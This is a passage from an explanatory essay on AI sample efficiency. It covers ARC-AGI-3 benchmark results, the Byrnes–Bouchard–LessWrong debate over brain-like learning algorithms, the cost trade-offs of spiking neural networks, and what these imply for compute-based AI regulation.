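How far automation can go without better sample efficiency therefore depends on how much work is common rather than unusual or changing. The LessWrong essay predicts that models could quickly take over many jobs even if they stayed 100 times less sample-efficient than people. People would keep an advantage where training a model costs more than the wages it saves, and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain the model. Patel thinks there is more such work than many people assume. He would bet that demand for human software engineers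 will be higher in 2028 than it is now, partly because engineers often deal with problems unlike any in a model's training data.

Patel also doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He believes models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, including data that models generate through reinforcement learning. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can train on a closed model's answers but can't copy its secret training methods, so he infers that data explains most of the improvement. This is suggestive at best, because good ideas about training also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

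If he is right, AI has improved quickly in recent years without becoming much more sample-efficient. That weakens the idea that systems that need a lot of data must soon stop improving, though it doesn't show that they will reach AGI. Patel says the leading laboratories hope to get around the problem by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. This could work if finding a better learning method mostly takes running many experiments on computers, which models can practise. If it takes the kind of thinking that can't be practised in advance, the automated researchers would already need the ability they were trying to create.

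### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to test learning more directly. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves to the game. The 62.7% score is the fairest one to compare with the earlier scores.

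The gain is evidence that current methods can produce systems that learn unfamiliar tasks from limited experience. A model that moved at random until it won would score badly even if it finished every game. The model also has to learn in context, from the game itself.

But the score doesn't account for what the model learned before the game began. OpenAI doesn't publish how much data Astra trained on, so nobody outside the company can measure the "priors" in Chollet's formula. Developers can also train models on the benchmark's public games or on thousands of similar ones, so part of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% could come from extensive practice at exploring small games. That skill is useful but may not transfer to running a laboratory.

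The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The weights were the same, so the higher score doesn't reflect better learning during training. It suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of past observations. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that pretrained models have rapidly become more sample-efficient at learning new games, but not that training a model now takes less data. Efficiency within a new task may be enough for someone who wants a machine that can cope with unfamiliar work, provided the work fits in the model's input and resembles something in its training.

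### Byrnes, Bouchard and the LessWrong essay

People have long disagreed about what the gap between humans and machines implies for the future of AI. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that, once someone does, a single gaming graphics card will be able to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, also believes something fundamental is missing, but concludes that AGI is far off because nobody knows how to supply it. The LessWrong essay disagrees with both and argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, while known methods could close most of the rest.

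Byrnes set out part of his case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a post from 2021. It starts from an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra of the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 30:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

This much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra gave forecasts based on this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5%. She also multiplied the estimate by a factor centred on 1,000, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts.

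Byrnes expects that factor to be much less than 1. His example is a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating every neuron and connection takes many operations, but a programmer who understands the circuit can replace it with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ). He thinks the brain's learning algorithm could be simplified in the same way.

Cotra also objected that if training were this cheap, a rich company would probably have done it already. Byrnes replies that no company can use an algorithm nobody knows. He also rejects using current networks' huge data needs as a guide, because an algorithm that works like the brain's should need about as much data as the brain does.

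That last step depends on such an algorithm existing, which the post assumes without proof. Byrnes says he does not exactly believe the post's assumptions. If they hold, he considers it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training would cost less than $10 million and that the technology would mature within ten years of the discovery.

His guess about the gaming card is even bolder. A top gaming card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would take over 300 years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Cotra estimates for a lifetime. To finish in one year, training could use only about 3 × 10²¹ operations, some 300 times fewer. For that to be enough, most of the brain's activity would have to be as replaceable as the 30-neuron loop.

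The LessWrong author thinks the ingredients for better learning already exist, including world models, replay of old experience, artificial data and ways to keep learning after training. Most of them get more from each example by doing more computation on it. The author therefore expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can provide. The savings measured in the NanoGPT Slowrun fit this pattern of using more computation to learn from less data.

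The essay describes one method, early training on cellular automata, as saving both data and computation. Stern and colleagues' results on starting weights weaken that example, which strengthens the essay's main claim that further savings in data will usually require more computation.

The author doesn't expect the brain's learning rule to help much, either. Researchers have designed several substitutes for backpropagation that a brain could plausibly use, but these have to work with noisy, local signals. Graphics processors don't have those limits, so the substitutes have no obvious advantage on them. Many also need more computation, for instance because the network has to run repeatedly before each update.

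In his replies to the essay, Byrnes says he expects AGI to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than because of sample efficiency. Even a perfect explanation of the data gap would therefore leave most of his case intact. He also objected to how the essay originally contrasted him with Bouchard, since both think a new approach is necessary and differ mostly about how soon it may come and how worried people should be. The essay's author agreed and changed the wording.

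They still disagree about whether extra computation counts as an answer. Byrnes accepts that repeating text or practising in a world model is valuable when data is scarce. But he thinks it has little to do with how people learn, for the same reason he gave about playing chess in one's head. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. That would let people get a lot of practice from little experience, much as EfficientZero V2 does. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, but he gives no reasons in the exchange.

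The same commenter suggests that another missing ability is planning in large steps. A person who wants a diamond in Minecraft thinks of a dozen goals, such as "find wood" and "make a pickaxe", instead of thousands of mouse and keyboard actions. A world model that predicts only the next instant has to work through every action. Language can describe steps of any size, so language models may already plan this way to some extent, but few agents use such planning to learn from less experience.

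Other evidence suggests that the known ingredients are hard to combine. According to the essay, rewards for reaching new situations explain the success of Agent57, which in 2020 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, including Private Eye, where EfficientZero V2 scored almost nothing after two hours of play. But Agent57 played for billions of frames. It would take further work to combine Agent57's ability to explore with EfficientZero V2's ability to learn quickly in a single agent. One commenter objects that the parts of the Transformer also existed for about 20 years before anyone assembled them.

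On the evidence so far, the LessWrong author better explains why the raw ratios are so large. It is much less certain that familiar methods will close most of the remaining gap, because nobody has combined them in a system that learns language, movement and practical skills as a person does. This uncertainty doesn't favour Bouchard's conclusion over Byrnes's, since any discovery that is needed could take decades or happen next year.

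AGI could also arrive while the gap remains. One commenter expects this to happen as models grow from about ten trillion parameters towards a quadrillion, with reinforcement learning making up for poor sample efficiency. The commenter doesn't expect such an AGI to lead quickly to machines far more capable than people, because it would be slow to learn deep new skills.

### Would spiking networks be worth the extra computation?

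Nathan Helm-Burger and Rohin Shah discussed this question on the same forum. Helm-Burger guessed that SNNs take at least 10 times, and probably about 100 times, as much computation to train as conventional networks. He thought SNNs would be similarly capable and "somewhat more efficient at learning from data". Shah asked why that would matter, since conventional networks should get to AGI sooner if computation is more likely to be the bottleneck than data.

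The answer depends on the price of an example. Suppose a conventional network needs a million trials with a robot to learn a task, plus $1 million of computation. An SNN needs only half a million trials, but its computation costs $10 million or $100 million. The total costs would be:

| Price of one trial | Conventional network | SNN, 10 times the computation | SNN, 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
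| $5 | $6 million | $12.5 million | $102.5 million |
| $50 | $51 million | $35 million | $125 million |
| $500 | $501 million | $260 million | $350 million |

If the SNN uses ten times the computation, it saves money only when a trial costs more than $18. At a hundred times the computation, the threshold is $198. Some work with robots or in laboratories might cost that much per trial, but web text costs almost nothing per example.

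Even when trials are expensive, an engineer could spend the extra computation on conventional networks instead. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, about nine times as much computation reduced the text needed by a further factor of 1.3, and about 117 times as much reduced it by a factor of 2.6. An SNN that halved the data needed would beat that if it used ten times the computation, but not if it used a hundred times. These savings were measured on text, so they are only a rough guide to robotics. The example also assumes that SNNs save data, but in Saunders and colleagues' experiments a spiking language model appeared to need more text than its conventional counterpart.

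Two things could make the trade more attractive. If the computation available for training keeps growing fourfold each year, that growth would offset a tenfold handicap in about 20 months and a hundredfold handicap in about 40. If the supply of text hardly grows over the same period, companies might have more computation than they could use well on their data. Neuromorphic chips might also use much less energy for each spiking operation, although the large savings reported so far are mostly for running small networks rather than training large ones.

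Helm-Burger's proposal was about a more extreme case, a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has a trillion times more computation. He listed algorithms that would then become worth trying. His favourite was a greatly enlarged version of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, and he was 95% confident that it would lead to AGI. He gave his other candidates, including SNNs, about 5% each. Shah predicted that none of them would work.

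Shah also said that spikes would make a big difference if an SNN could become an AGI after something like 15 years of human experience and a conventional network couldn't. The additional computation would then matter little. Using Cotra's estimate of 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime, an SNN that needed a hundred times more would use 10²⁶, which would cost about $1 billion at 2019 prices. Large AI companies could afford that. But learning everything from one childhood would require much more than being "somewhat more efficient", and Shah thought it would be surprising if spikes alone made it possible.

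### What this means for limits on computing power

Some governments try to control advanced AI through computing power. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, using 10²⁵ training operations as its main threshold. Whether these measures keep working depends on how AI systems come to need less data.

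If Byrnes is right, controls on computing power could fail suddenly. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the European threshold, and a year of computing on one gaming card is about 1/3,000 of that threshold. Companies and individuals already own enough chips for such training, so export controls would come too late. Governments would have to rely on other measures, such as controlling how people use the systems or who has access to the algorithm.

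If learning from less data continues to require more computation, as the LessWrong author expects, limits on training remain useful. A developer who wanted to train an AGI on little data would need more chips than before. Limits also remain useful if developers continue to depend on huge amounts of data, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation to generate examples.

The LessWrong author is less confident about limits on running models. Developers have good commercial reasons to make finished models small, so an AGI that took a huge data centre to train might run on a gaming graphics card. Anyone who obtained its weights could then use it, so controls would have to apply before the developer released the weights or someone stole them. The author thinks the AGI could not improve itself much on the same card, because updating a world model, replaying experience and planning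 all take a lot of computation.

If Bouchard is right, it will be some time before limits on computing power determine when AGI arrives, and governments would have to justify those limits by the harm that present systems can do. But the missing idea might come with little warning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training all the leading models within one year, 2025, and a commenter on the essay expects a new breakthrough to spread about as fast.

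SNNs of the kind Helm-Burger describes would make limits based on operation counts easier to enforce, at least on ordinary hardware. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train as a conventional network would take between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as an SNN, enough to reach the European threshold. Neuromorphic chips would make operations harder to count, because they skip most of the work when no spike arrives and often replace a multiplication with a simpler addition. Regulators would have to decide whether skipped operations count, and export rules based on the speed of graphics processors might not cover neuromorphic chips.
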